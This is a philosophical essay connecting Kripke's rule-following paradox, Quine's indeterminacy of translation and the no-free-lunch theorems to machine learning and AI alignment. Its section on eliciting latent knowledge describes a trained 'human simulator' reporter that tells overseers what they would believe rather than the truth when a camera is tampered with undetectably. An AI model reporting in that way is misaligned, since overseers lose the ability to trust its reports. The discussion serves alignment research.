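The Wittgenstein of Kripke's book accepts that no fact determines what a person means by a word, and tries to keep our talk of meaning without one. Instead of asking what makes "Jones means addition by 'plus'" true, he asks when people may say it and why saying it is useful. They may say it when Jones's answers agree with theirs often enough and her mistakes look like ordinary slips. It is useful because somebody who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts the same way. If a person were isolated from birth, whatever seemed right to them would be right, so none of their answers could be called a mistake.

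Simon Blackburn objects that a community's dispositions are finite too. Everything its members would ever say fits both addition and some function that differs from it at enormous numbers. Wright (1984) similarly concludes that the community does no better than the individual when it comes to objective meaning. This is a good objection to anyone who offers communal agreement as the fact the sceptic asked for, but Kripke doesn't. Boghossian and others press a different objection that seems harder to avoid. Even if sentences about meaning do something other than state facts, there must still be correct and incorrect ways to use them, and the sceptic can ask what determines which are correct.

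Many readers think Wittgenstein never accepted the paradox himself. Later in section 201 he says that it rests on a misunderstanding, because there is a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker argued in 1984 that he raised the paradox to expose a mistake. On their reading, no interpretation can settle by itself what counts as following a rule, so people have to show their understanding in what they do. They add that a practice requires regularity over time but not a group, so a solitary person like Robinson Crusoe could have one. They call Kripke's conclusion "conceptual nihilism" and consider it self-refuting, because if it were true, the words stating it would mean nothing.

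John McDowell argues that Kripke assumes that whatever is in a person's mind needs interpreting before anything can agree or conflict with it. Without this assumption, the regress never starts, and McDowell thinks there is then no problem left to solve. A reasonable reply, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that we can drop the assumption and still ask what makes 125 the right answer and 5 the wrong one. Even if Kripke was wrong about Wittgenstein, his argument could still be sound.

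### Recent defences of dispositions and naturalness

Blackburn tried to defend the appeal to dispositions by arguing that a glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before it got there. Perhaps Jones is disposed to add enormous numbers in the same sense. Boghossian replied in 2015 that the glass could be physically the same on Alpha Centauri, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe. With a brain that size she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean she has the potential to become world champion.

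In 2020, Jared Warren proposed a way to separate mistakes from meaning. On his account, Jones means addition if she is stably disposed to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing, such as drink or exhaustion, is interfering with her thinking. Her disposition is stable if the ratio of other answers to sums tends towards zero as she does more problems. These conditions are defined without referring to meaning, so the account is not circular.

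The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Jones could satisfy the whole description while meaning some function like quus and constantly miscalculating it. To exclude this, Warren would apparently have to add that she means addition. But he could answer that this begs the question, because he proposes that meaning addition consists in satisfying the description. Henry Jackman (2024) argues that Kripke's objections work only if each word's meaning depends on the dispositions to use that word alone. If meaning depends on all of a person's dispositions together, Smith's readiness to accept correction when someone shows him the missing carry might count in favour of his meaning addition.

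David Lewis applied his idea of natural properties to the problem in 1983. Nothing in Jones amounts to an intention to treat big numbers differently. Quus does treat them differently, which makes it "worse by a disjunction", so addition is the more eligible meaning. He thinks naturalness is part of what makes it true that she means addition. Kripke's reply about simplicity doesn't directly apply, because it concerns simplicity as evidence for a hidden fact about Jones. Boghossian doubts, however, that any one notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. James Shaw has defended a version that relies only on ordinary ideas of regularity. On his view, Jones means addition because it is the most regular and uniform way to continue from her clearly good answers. One can still ask what to say about people who find different things regular, as Goodman's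 grue speakers do.

### Could a machine settle it?

Jones might build an adding machine and say that by "plus" she means whatever function the machine computes. Kripke discusses this idea in the book and at greater length in a 1984 lecture, which *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) describes from a transcript. The lecture criticizes functionalism, which compares mental states to the states of a computer program. The same program can run on a machine that carries a 1 by turning a gear and on one that does it by sending an electric pulse. Functionalists hold that a mental state is likewise defined by the role it plays, whatever the material.

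Kripke explains in his lecture why a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed amount of storage, can add numbers of any length but can't multiply them. A Turing machine can do both because its storage has no limit, but it is an abstract program, and any physical copy of it has limited memory and will eventually break. Burgess defines "nultiplication" as a function that gives the product for inputs below $N$ and zero otherwise, where $N$ is greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. No output from a pocket calculator will ever show that it is multiplying rather than nultiplying.

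The obvious reply is that the calculator *would* give the product if it never broke down. But what counts as a breakdown depends on which program the machine is supposed to be running:

| Answer to 68 + 57 | As an adding machine | As a quus machine |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | working | broken |
| 5 | broken | working |

*The Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (dimenerno, 2025) gives the example of an eccentric designer who builds a machine that adds by means of falling gears and melting wires. As Burgess puts it, an object malfunctions only when considered as an implementation of a particular program, so malfunctioning is not a physical property of the object itself. We rarely notice this because people build calculators with a program in mind, and we use their intentions to decide which outputs are errors. If a machine fell from the sky, we would have no such intentions to use. We are in the same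 position with human brains, unless somebody designed them and told us what they were for. So Jones can't use the machine to explain what she means, because someone has to mean something before the machine can make a mistake.

Jeff Buechner explained this argument in full in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011), and extended it to computers in general in *Does Kripke’s Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* (2018). The same physical process can be normal operation for a machine that computes $F$ and a breakdown for a machine that computes $G$. If no test can distinguish the two, somebody has to stipulate which function the machine computes, and there is no fact of the matter apart from that stipulation. Buechner denies that this is the ordinary kind of doubt that further evidence might settle. He also asks which user gets to make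 the stipulation, but leaves the question unanswered.

*Two New Philosophical Problems for Robo-Ethics* (2018) applies the argument to robots. The question of whether robots should perform risky surgery becomes whether they should do so given certain stipulations about what actions they are performing. The paper considers the objections that a diagnostic tool could identify the function, or that engineers can prove software correct. Neither seems to remove the need for somebody's intention. A diagnostic tool checks a machine against a specification, and a proof of correctness shows that a program meets one, so in both cases someone has to supply the specification.

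Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that functionalists can avoid the circularity with a small and natural addition to the standard account of physical computation. For example, they could describe the operating conditions in purely physical terms, such as a range of temperatures and voltages with every part intact, and say that the machine computes whatever function it would compute if those conditions continued. Kripke could object that we chose these conditions because we already knew what the machine was for. But a functionalist can reply that how we chose them doesn't matter, as long as the conditions don't mention a program.

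A machine's internal structure also helps show which function it computes. An adding machine repeats the same carrying step for every digit, whereas a machine built to compute quus needs some part that responds to 57. Anyone who calls a machine without such a part a quus machine has to say that it was defective from the start. That seems perverse, and a functionalist who rejects the quus interpretation for this reason is relying on something close to Lewis's naturalness.

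### What a network computes and what it should compute

Suppose designers train a neural network on sums of numbers below 57, and the trained network answers 5 when given 68 + 57. (Real experiments on arithmetic are messier.) We can ask which function the network computes and which it should compute.

If we treat the network as a piece of mathematics, there is an answer to what it computes. The weights and the architecture, together with the rules for arithmetic and rounding, define a function $f_w$ that gives an output for every permitted input. (If the network chooses its answers partly at random, the output is a set of probabilities.) Anyone with the weights can work out $f_w(68, 57)$. Nobody could check every input, but each one has a definite output. This removes the finitude objection to dispositions, which is that Jones has no disposition to add numbers too long for her to finish reading.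 $f_w$ has no such gap among its permitted inputs, so any quus-like alternative must give a different output for at least one of them.

The chip that runs the network is a physical object, so Kripke's point about machines applies to it. If a stray electrical fault makes it display 125 when $f_w$ gives 5, we call this a hardware error because people intended the chip to run those weights. They have usually written down which weights and number format they want, so there is little to dispute. But different rounding rules can define slightly different functions, so we can speak of *the* function of a network only after someone has specified the rounding rules.

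None of this settles what the network should compute. The weights yield 5, and the hardware did not malfunction. The 5 is an error only by the standard of addition, and nothing in the weights makes addition the standard. The training examples don't either, and nor does an objective that only scores answers to them, because quus fits every example. The 5 is wrong because the designers meant addition. Kripke's complaint about dispositions therefore applies fully to the network, even though we know its dispositions far better than we could know Jones's.

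An inductive bias towards addition would make the network likely to answer 125, but it would not make that answer correct. If Lewis or Shaw is right, something like simplicity helps determine what the *designers* meant. A network that ranked functions in the same way would then tend to learn the function they meant.

If Kripke's sceptic is right about people, there is no fact about whether the designers meant addition either. For sums this hardly matters in practice, because the designers all agree on 125 and would correct the network. It matters more for an aim like "be helpful", where people who agree about every training example may disagree about a new case. The community-based answer does not cover cases where the community has no settled response. The intended function may itself be incomplete there, and studying the network more closely would not complete it. The designers could add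 principles in words, which often works with people, but the model would still have to apply those words to new cases.

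## Quine's rabbit and the limits of more data

Green and grue are different functions, as are plus and quus, so some further example would separate each pair, even if nobody has it yet. In separate arguments about translation and scientific theories, Quine claimed that two accounts can conflict even though no possible observation favors either. Such accounts would be rival interpretations of a single function.

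### What does "gavagai" refer to?

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist studying a language that no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means something like "Look, a rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in many situations and noting when speakers agree. Quine used the term "stimulus meaning" for the range of experiences that would prompt a speaker to agree or disagree with a sentence. Suppose the stimulus meaning of "Gavagai" is the same as that of the one-word English sentence "Rabbit".

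Quine accepted that the linguist can then translate the whole sentence, but he denied that this settles what the word "gavagai" applies to. It could apply to rabbits, to rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life), or to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on the rabbit. Whenever one of these is in view, the others are too, so speakers would agree to "Gavagai?" in exactly the same situations whichever one the word applied to. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it and a stage of it.

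Suppose the linguist points to a rabbit's ear and then its foot, and asks whether this is the same gavagai as that. The speaker says yes. An ear and a foot are different parts, so the answer rules out "rabbit part" as a translation only if the expression the linguist translated as "is the same as" really means that. If it means "belongs to the same rabbit as", the speaker's answer is also true of parts. The words for "one" and "two" can be retranslated in a similar way to fit the answers to questions about counting. Each translation of "gavagai" comes with its own translations of these other words, and each combination fits everything speakers say.

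Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, describes this as the basis of Quine's "argument from below", which concludes that there is no fact of the matter about what words refer to. Quine's general thesis, the indeterminacy of translation, also covers whole sentences. According to EBSCO's *Word and Object by Willard Van Orman Quine*, two systems of translation could both fit all of the speakers' dispositions to speak and still not be equivalent. Kripke's sceptic reaches a similar conclusion but lets Jones appeal to her whole mental life, whereas Quine's linguist works only from behavior.

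In practice the linguist writes down "rabbit". According to Quine, she assumes that the speakers resemble her enough to have a short word for rabbits and no short word for rabbit parts. This assumption is an unusual inductive bias because no later observation could show that it had misled her.

Gareth Evans objected in 1975 that translating "gavagai" as "rabbit part" fits poorly with how speakers combine words. Suppose they accept "white gavagai" for a white rabbit but not for a brown rabbit with a white foot. If "gavagai" applied to rabbit parts, the foot would be a white gavagai, and they should accept the phrase in both cases. The linguist can keep the translation by making the word for "white" mean "part of a white rabbit", but speakers also use that word for huts and clouds, so it needs a special clause for rabbits. Evans thought a theory of meaning should explain how people understand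 combinations they have never heard, and the special clause doesn't help explain that.

A defender of Quine can make the change everywhere at once, so that every noun applies to parts of things and "white" applies to parts of white things. This translation needs no special clause and again fits all the speech, but it is more roundabout than the ordinary one. That counts against it only if the simpler translation describes something in the speakers, such as how they store and combine words. Evans thought the simpler translation did. Quine treated behavior as the only evidence about meaning, so for him the simpler translation is just more convenient.

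### Theories that agree on every observation

Quine's thesis about science builds on an argument by the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who held that scientists can test hypotheses only in groups. In an example of his given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Léon Foucault's experiment showed that light travels faster in air. Duhem denied that this refuted the particle hypothesis. The prediction also relied on assumptions about how water acts on the particles, so the experiment showed only that at least one member of the group was false.

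Astronomers have had to make this kind of choice. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, they kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and Einstein's theory of general relativity later explained the discrepancy. Quine extended Duhem's point to all beliefs. Someone could go on believing that there are brick houses on Elm Street whatever they saw there, if they were willing to conclude that they were on another street or hallucinating.

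Duhem's argument is about what to give up when a prediction fails. A stronger thesis, usually associated with Quine, is that two theories could agree on every possible observation and still conflict. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gives the example of adding to Newton's mechanics either the claim that the universe as a whole is at rest or the claim that it is drifting at a constant speed. Both versions predict the same measurable motions. One can still think there is a fact about whether the universe is drifting, even if nobody could discover it. Quine's claim about translation goes further, because he thought even a complete and true physics would leave the translation of "gavagai" open.

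*Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin* (2020), a university handout about two critics of the stronger thesis, divides that thesis into two claims. The first is that every successful theory has rivals with the same observable consequences, and the second is that no conceivable evidence could settle the choice between theories. Laudan and Leplin rejected both in 1991, and used Duhem's point against the first. If a theory has observable consequences only in combination with other assumptions, those consequences change when the assumptions change or when new instruments make more things observable. For example, if physicists found a particle that exists only in absolute motion, they could test whether the universe is drifting. A finding that two theories have the same observable consequences therefore holds only for the science of its time.

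Laudan and Leplin disputed the second claim, arguing that evidence can support a hypothesis without being one of its consequences. Suppose a broad theory implies hypotheses A and B. Evidence for A supports the broad theory and, through it, B. A rival to B with the same observable consequences may get no such support.

This is a good case against the claim that *every* theory has rivals that no evidence could exclude. Schuler and Severo, who separate four versions of the underdetermination thesis, likewise conclude that the strongest are only conjectures. The case is less effective against particular rivals built to match a theory exactly. Another common reply is that the theory and its rival are really one theory written in two ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* answers that this requires strong assumptions about how theoretical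 claims get their meaning. Physicists can usually leave the question open, because both theories give the same predictions.

### Inferring what a person wants from everything they do

Designers who can't write down what people want might use inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers those wants from what people do. Duhem's point applies here, because a person's wants predict behavior only when combined with an assumption about how well the person acts on them.

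Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much this leaves open. They describe a person's behavior with a policy $\pi$, which gives the action the person would take in every possible situation. A reward function $R$ gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1, according to how much the person wants it. A planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all of the person's rationality, habits and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ explains the behavior if

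$$p(R) = \pi$$

They assume that the AI already knows $\pi$ completely. It can predict what the person would do in any situation, including ones that never arise, so it could learn nothing from observing more behavior.

Here is an invented example. Maria can have coffee or tea at breakfast and again after dinner, and she always takes coffee. Most people who know her would say that she wants coffee at breakfast and tea after dinner, because evening coffee keeps her awake, but that she orders coffee out of habit. At least four pairs explain her policy:

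| Planner | Reward | What Maria drinks | What an AI maximizing the reward would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 for coffee, 0 for tea | Coffee, coffee | Coffee, coffee |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 for coffee, 0 for tea | Coffee, coffee | Tea, tea |
| Ignores the reward and picks coffee | 0 for everything | Coffee, coffee | Anything |
| Picks the highest reward at breakfast, and coffee from habit after dinner | 1 for coffee at breakfast and tea after dinner, otherwise 0 | Coffee, coffee | Coffee, tea |

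The same constructions work for any policy. The rational planner is paired with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward gives the anti-rational pair. If planners are unrestricted, any reward function fits any policy, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever an AI then does, its shortfall under some still-possible reward function is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

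Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Doubling every reward, for instance, doesn't change how the person ranks actions. By watching an ideally rational person in enough other environments, researchers can distinguish some reward functions that they couldn't distinguish in one. If the person may be irrational in unknown ways, more environments don't necessarily help.

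### Why simplicity does not pick out the reasonable pair

The obvious remedy is a prior that favors simple explanations. Let $K(p, R)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the pair. Writing $p_\pi$ for the planner that ignores its reward and always produces $\pi$, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that for every pair that explains the behavior,

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

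where $c$ is a small constant. To see why, start with the shortest program for any pair $(p, R)$. Applying $p$ to $R$ gives the policy $\pi$. A few more instructions turn $\pi$ into a planner that ignores its input, and add a reward of zero. The rational and anti-rational pairs are just as easy to build from $\pi$. All three are therefore within $c$ bits of the simplest explanation there is.

A similar argument covers the reversed version of any pair, including the reasonable one. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward as its negative. Then $(-p, -R)$ produces the same behavior as $(p, R)$, and

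$$|K(-p, -R) - K(p, R)| \le c$$

because a short program reverses the signs and running it again restores them. Even a few bits could favor one version noticeably, but which version they favor may depend on a detail such as whether the programming language has a shorter command for "maximize" or for "minimize".

Aaronson's point that the choice of language matters less in larger learning problems doesn't help here, because the AI already has all of the behavior. The result still assumes a reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that one could design a language in which the correct pair has the description "0" and every other pair has a very long one, but the designer would already have to know the correct pair.

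They also conjecture that the reasonable pair is much more complex than the three simple ones. A reasonable planner has to specify each bias in detail. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the planner would have to capture both the size of this effect and the reason it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. So a reasonable pair contains information about whoever is judging the behavior, which isn't in the behavior itself. The conjecture is plausible, but the argument about reversed signs doesn't depend on it, and a reversed reward could be disastrous.

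Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help either. If the measure counts a program's running time as well as its length, the three simple pairs remain about as simple as before. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude these three, but it would allow mixtures that use one of them in some situations and another elsewhere.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, compares this with physics. Suppose that tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence could favor general relativity over the angels, but this hardly matters, because both give the same predictions. Two accounts of Maria also predict the same behavior, and an AI that only had to imitate her could use either. The choice between them matters when the AI discards the planner and maximizes the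 reward. One commenter gives two examples. An AI might conclude that people who drink coffee would really rather not. It might also conclude that people want heroin, since those who try it behave as if they want it, and that everyone else is making a mistake by abstaining.

### Added assumptions and evidence from inside

People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and their judgments often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that people's preferences are unknowable. Their impossibility result applies to people too, so people must share assumptions they didn't get from observing behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and suggest building a small set into the AI and letting it learn the rest from data.

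A common assumption is that people are rational apart from random slips. This excludes the anti-rational planner, but it is too strong, because people also make the same mistakes repeatedly. An AI that assumed only random slips would conclude that Maria wants coffee after dinner. Some researchers have tried modeling particular biases, such as caring too much about the immediate future. Others start with a nearly rational planner and let it adapt to a person's behavior. These methods can work well for the cases they cover, but someone still has to supply the assumption that people start out nearly rational.

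Asking Maria what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also something she does and so is already part of the policy. The anti-rational planner accounts for it just as it accounts for her choice of drink. To treat the answer as evidence of what she wants, the AI must assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants. That assumption is often sensible, but it is normative, and people's answers about their own values can change with the order of the questions.

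One can also look for evidence other than behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling in a poker game against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is playing very confidently. She might want money and expect to win, or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose. In one version of the example, her brain runs an algorithm that estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are above one half. In the other, it estimates them from Bob's manner and calls if they are below one half. Both algorithms lead her to call in this hand, but reading the one her brain runs would show what she wanted.

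This is the kind of evidence that Laudan and Leplin had in mind, since a new instrument makes more things observable. It is also what Evans thought mattered for translation. But it works only if whoever reads the algorithm knows that a variable labelled "chance of winning" stands for the chance of winning. Nobody has labelled the states of a human brain, so researchers would have to decide what each state refers to, which is Quine's question about "gavagai" again.

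### When the deciding cases exist but nobody can label them

Some underdetermination lies between a simple shortage of data and the case of Maria. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. Its designers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using only scenes that people fully understand. One possible reporter, the direct translator, puts the AI's own picture into human terms, so it gives the true answer if that picture is right. Another, the human simulator, gives the answer that a person would reach from watching the video. Both have the same loss if the training labels are all correct, and the simulator has a lower loss if people got some wrong. The two reporters give different answers when someone tampers with the camera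 in a way no person could notice. One correctly labelled scene of this kind would count against the simulator, but the people who supply the labels would get it wrong.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in general that a training method may produce the simulator even when every piece of feedback is correct, if the method is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training. They also prove that if the evaluators make mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal for the training reward is a simulator. Real training methods have inductive biases, so the first result doesn't show how often they would produce a simulator. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and the humans divide the world into the same variables, which sets Quine's problem aside. They suggest that future work could base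 feedback on what happens inside the model as well as on its answers.

### Quine in recent work on AI

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) consider whether people and AI systems divide up the world in the same way. They use the gavagai argument to claim that people and AI systems need shared concepts before they can share values. Fluent use of a word like "pedestrian" doesn't show that a model has our concept of a pedestrian. They recommend connecting words to images and other experience, and letting people and AI systems correct each other in conversation, as people do among themselves.

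Rane and colleagues' practical examples are much easier to fix than Quine's. In one, a model had learned to apply the label "wolf" to snow, as the cow detector might rely on grass. A picture of a wolf without snow would expose this, but no picture can distinguish a rabbit from its undetached parts. Rane and colleagues also want to judge whether two speakers understand each other by their shared conceptual structure, not just by their use of language. Quine would have asked what evidence besides behavior could show that the speakers share such a structure.

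Cordella and Cappelli (2026), in *Intercepting the Kangaroo*, tested when further evidence can settle a translation. They built a world of 32 scenes that vary in shape, color, motion and number, and an artificial language with six words such as "zumu", which means red and fast. A scripted learner had to work out the meanings from what a speaker said about each scene. The speaker was usually a simple program and sometimes a language model. The learner kept a list of 32 candidate meanings and crossed off those that didn't fit. In the full method, it also picked scenes on which the remaining candidates disagreed, and recorded its prediction before the speaker answered. The learner ended up accepting at least one wrong translation in 12 of 50 runs when it chose its test scenes at random, and in none when it used the full method.

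They then set traps by giving a word a decoy meaning and first showing the learner only scenes where the decoy and the true meaning agree. For "zumu" the decoy was "red triangle". Two methods that never left these scenes chose the decoy in all 50 runs. The full method never accepted a decoy as the only meaning, but how far it got depended on whether it could ask for scenes that would decide the matter:

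| True meaning and decoy | Deciding scenes | Correct | Several meanings left | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and fast, or red triangle | Available | 28 | 0 | 22 |
| Red and fast, or red triangle | Removed | 0 | 9 | 41 |
| Odd number, or still | Available | 39 | 11 | 0 |
| Odd number, or still | Removed | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The learner eliminated the decoy in every run where the deciding scenes were available. Without them, it either reported the meanings it couldn't tell apart or declined to translate the word. These results depend on a reliable speaker. When the speaker wrongly added or dropped each word 5% of the time, the learner accepted four wrong translations across 50 runs. The learner also needs the true meaning to be on its list of candidates. Two words with meanings outside the list stayed unresolved in all 30 runs, though the learner could recover their meanings when a language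 model proposed new candidates for it to test.

Cordella and Cappelli say that they reproduce only a limited form of Quine's problem. A slow red triangle would still separate "red and fast" from "red triangle", and the learner failed only because the experimenters had removed such scenes from its world. With "gavagai", no scene would separate rabbits from rabbit stages or rabbit parts. A learner could justifiably report at most all three together, and only if someone had included all three in its list of possible meanings.

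## Truth tables with hidden rows

Cordella and Cappelli's learner started with a list of 32 candidate meanings. If such a list contains every possible function, we can count exactly how many of them fit a given set of examples.

Suppose a committee has three members, Ann, Ben and Cora, and a learner has to work out from past votes when a motion passes. Each member votes yes or no, so the truth table has $2^3 = 8$ rows, one for each combination of votes. A rule assigns "pass" or "fail" to each row, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules.

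The learner has seen five of the eight rows. The motion failed when nobody voted yes, and also when only Ann, only Ben or only Cora did. It passed when Ben and Cora voted yes and Ann voted no. Each of these rows halves the number of rules that fit, which leaves $256 / 2^5 = 8$:

| The motion passes if | Ann and Ben vote yes | Ann and Cora vote yes | All three vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least two members vote yes | pass | pass | pass |
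| exactly two members vote yes | pass | pass | fail |
| Ben and at least one other vote yes | pass | fail | pass |
| Cora and at least one other vote yes | fail | pass | pass |
| Ben and exactly one other vote yes | pass | fail | fail |
| Cora and exactly one other vote yes | fail | pass | fail |
| Ben and Cora both vote yes | fail | fail | pass |
| Ben and Cora vote yes and Ann votes no | fail | fail | fail |

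On each hidden row, four of the remaining rules give "pass" and four give "fail". The same even split occurs with any truth table, because the functions that still fit include every way of filling in the hidden rows. With $n$ yes-or-no inputs and $m$ different rows seen, $2^{2^n - m}$ functions remain. For 20 inputs there are 1,048,576 rows, so a learner who has seen a million of them still has $2^{48{,}576}$ functions to choose from.

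### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer turned this kind of counting into a theorem about learning. Take a finite set of inputs and a training set that leaves out at least one of them. A learner is any fixed procedure that takes the labelled training inputs and returns a function. If the true function is $f$, call the function it returns $h_f$, and let $\text{acc}(h_f, f)$ be the share of *unseen* inputs on which $h_f$ agrees with $f$. The simple version of the theorem is that, for every learner,

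$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{f} \text{acc}(h_f, f) = \frac{1}{2}$$

where the sum runs over all $N$ functions from the inputs to the two labels. Averaged over every function that might be the true one, no learner does better on unseen inputs than someone tossing a coin.

To prove this, pair each function $f$ with a twin $f'$ that gives the same labels on the training inputs and the opposite labels everywhere else. Both functions produce the same training examples, so the learner returns the same function $h$ in either case. On each unseen input $f$ and $f'$ disagree, so $h$ agrees with exactly one of them. It follows that

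$$\text{acc}(h, f) + \text{acc}(h, f') = 1$$

Every function belongs to exactly one such pair, so the average over all functions is 1/2.

In the committee example, the twin of "at least two members vote yes" is "Ben and Cora vote yes and Ann votes no". A learner that chooses the majority rule gets all three hidden rows right if that rule is true, but all three wrong if the twin is true.

The proof uses no facts about how the learner works, so it applies to a large neural network, to a rule that always answers "fail", and to a learner that expects every pattern to break. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) discusses the well-known example of cross-validation and anti-cross-validation. Cross-validation is the common practice of testing several methods on held-back examples and keeping the one that does best, while anti-cross-validation keeps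 the one that does worst. Wolpert held that the two are equally justified, since all algorithms are equivalent on average.

### Goodman's riddle or Hume's?

Machine learning researchers often trace the theorem to Hume, as Wolpert has. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that it formalizes Goodman's riddle instead. Hume asked what justifies any step from observed cases to unobserved ones. According to Lauc, the theorem shows that the examples support far too many such steps rather than none, which was Goodman's point. The twin in the proof also works like "grue", since it agrees with the original function on everything observed and reverses it on everything else.

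Lauc also restates the riddle in the theorem's form. How well an inductive strategy predicts unseen cases depends on the language its user describes the world in. If any language is allowed, every strategy's average accuracy over all languages is 1/2, because for each language in which it does well, there is another, with predicates like "grue", in which it does equally badly.

Lauc is right about the construction, because the proof needs a twin for every function, while Hume's argument doesn't need a second pattern. But the theorem gives every function equal weight, which Goodman never accepted, since he thought "green" was projectible and "grue" was not.

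Some people who use the theorem nevertheless argue much as Hume did. Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare the theorem to the first half of Hume's argument, that logic alone can't prove induction will work because there is no contradiction in supposing it fails. In the second half, Hume argued that past success can't justify induction either, because appealing to past success already relies on induction. The theorem has no equivalent of this second step, so it doesn't lead to Hume's sceptical conclusion by itself.

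### How many examples are enough?

Learning theory also contains guarantees that seem to contradict the theorem. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) gives the textbook version for a finite class $H$ of candidate functions.

Call a function bad if it is wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. One random example fits a given bad function with probability at most $1 - \varepsilon$, so $m$ independent examples all fit it with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. With $|H|$ functions in the class, the probability that even one bad function fits all the examples is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep this below a chosen risk $\delta$, it is enough to have

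$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Suppose that there are 20 yes-or-no inputs, and that we want at most 10% error ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) with 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$). The number of examples depends heavily on what the target might be:

| The target may be | Functions in the class | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| any rule about any three of the inputs | at most 291,840 | about 156 |
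| a conjunction, such as "input 3 is yes and input 7 is no" | $3^{20}$, about 3.5 billion | about 250 |
| any function at all | $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ | about 7.3 million |

(There are $3^{20}$ conjunctions because each input may have to be yes, may have to be no, or may not matter.)

In the last row, the number of examples is about seven times the number of different inputs. The bound is cautious, since about 2.4 million random draws would leave only a tenth of the inputs unseen. With either number of examples, a learner with no restriction on the target succeeds by seeing most of the truth table. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, because the theorem applies only to unseen inputs and the bound covers all inputs.

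Success on conjunctions is real generalization, because 250 examples cover less than 0.03% of the inputs. The theorem also allows this, because conjunctions are a tiny fraction of all functions and a learner that does well on them does correspondingly badly on others.

The bound depends on the size of the class, and the functions in it don't have to be simple. Mingard and colleagues note that people sometimes confuse class size with simplicity, and that the argument in the famous paper "Occam's Razor" is about class size. Their example is the class of functions of seven inputs that output 1 on exactly 32 of the 128 rows. Knowing that the target is one of these shrinks the class by a factor of more than 100 million, which improves the guarantee, even though the 1s are scattered at random in many of these functions.

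The bound also assumes that the target is in the class. If the target is far from every conjunction, probably no conjunction fits all 250 examples, so the learner at least finds out that something is wrong.

The other assumption is that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, and this can fail without warning. Suppose inputs 3 and 7 always have the same value in training. Then the rules "input 3 is yes" and "input 7 is yes" both fit the training examples, however many there are. As with the cow detector, the bound guarantees nothing for cases where the two values differ.

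### What the uniform average assumes

Wolpert thought that anyone who prefers one algorithm to another has to show that the real world favors it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert instead has to justify his own assumption, the uniform average over all functions. Under that average, each unseen label is a fair coin toss, whatever the learner has seen so far. Anyone who accepts this has already assumed that examples carry no information about other cases, and it follows that learning from examples doesn't help.

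Wolpert answered that one can replace the uniform average with some other weighting of the functions, but as many weightings favor algorithm A as algorithm B. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find this inconclusive because it treats all the *weightings* as equally important, which also needs a justification.

They accept a weaker claim that doesn't involve an average. For any learner that goes from data alone to a function, there is some target on which it does no better than chance while another learner does perfectly. The other learner can ignore its data and always return that target. So every such learner has an inductive bias, and that bias will sometimes be wrong.

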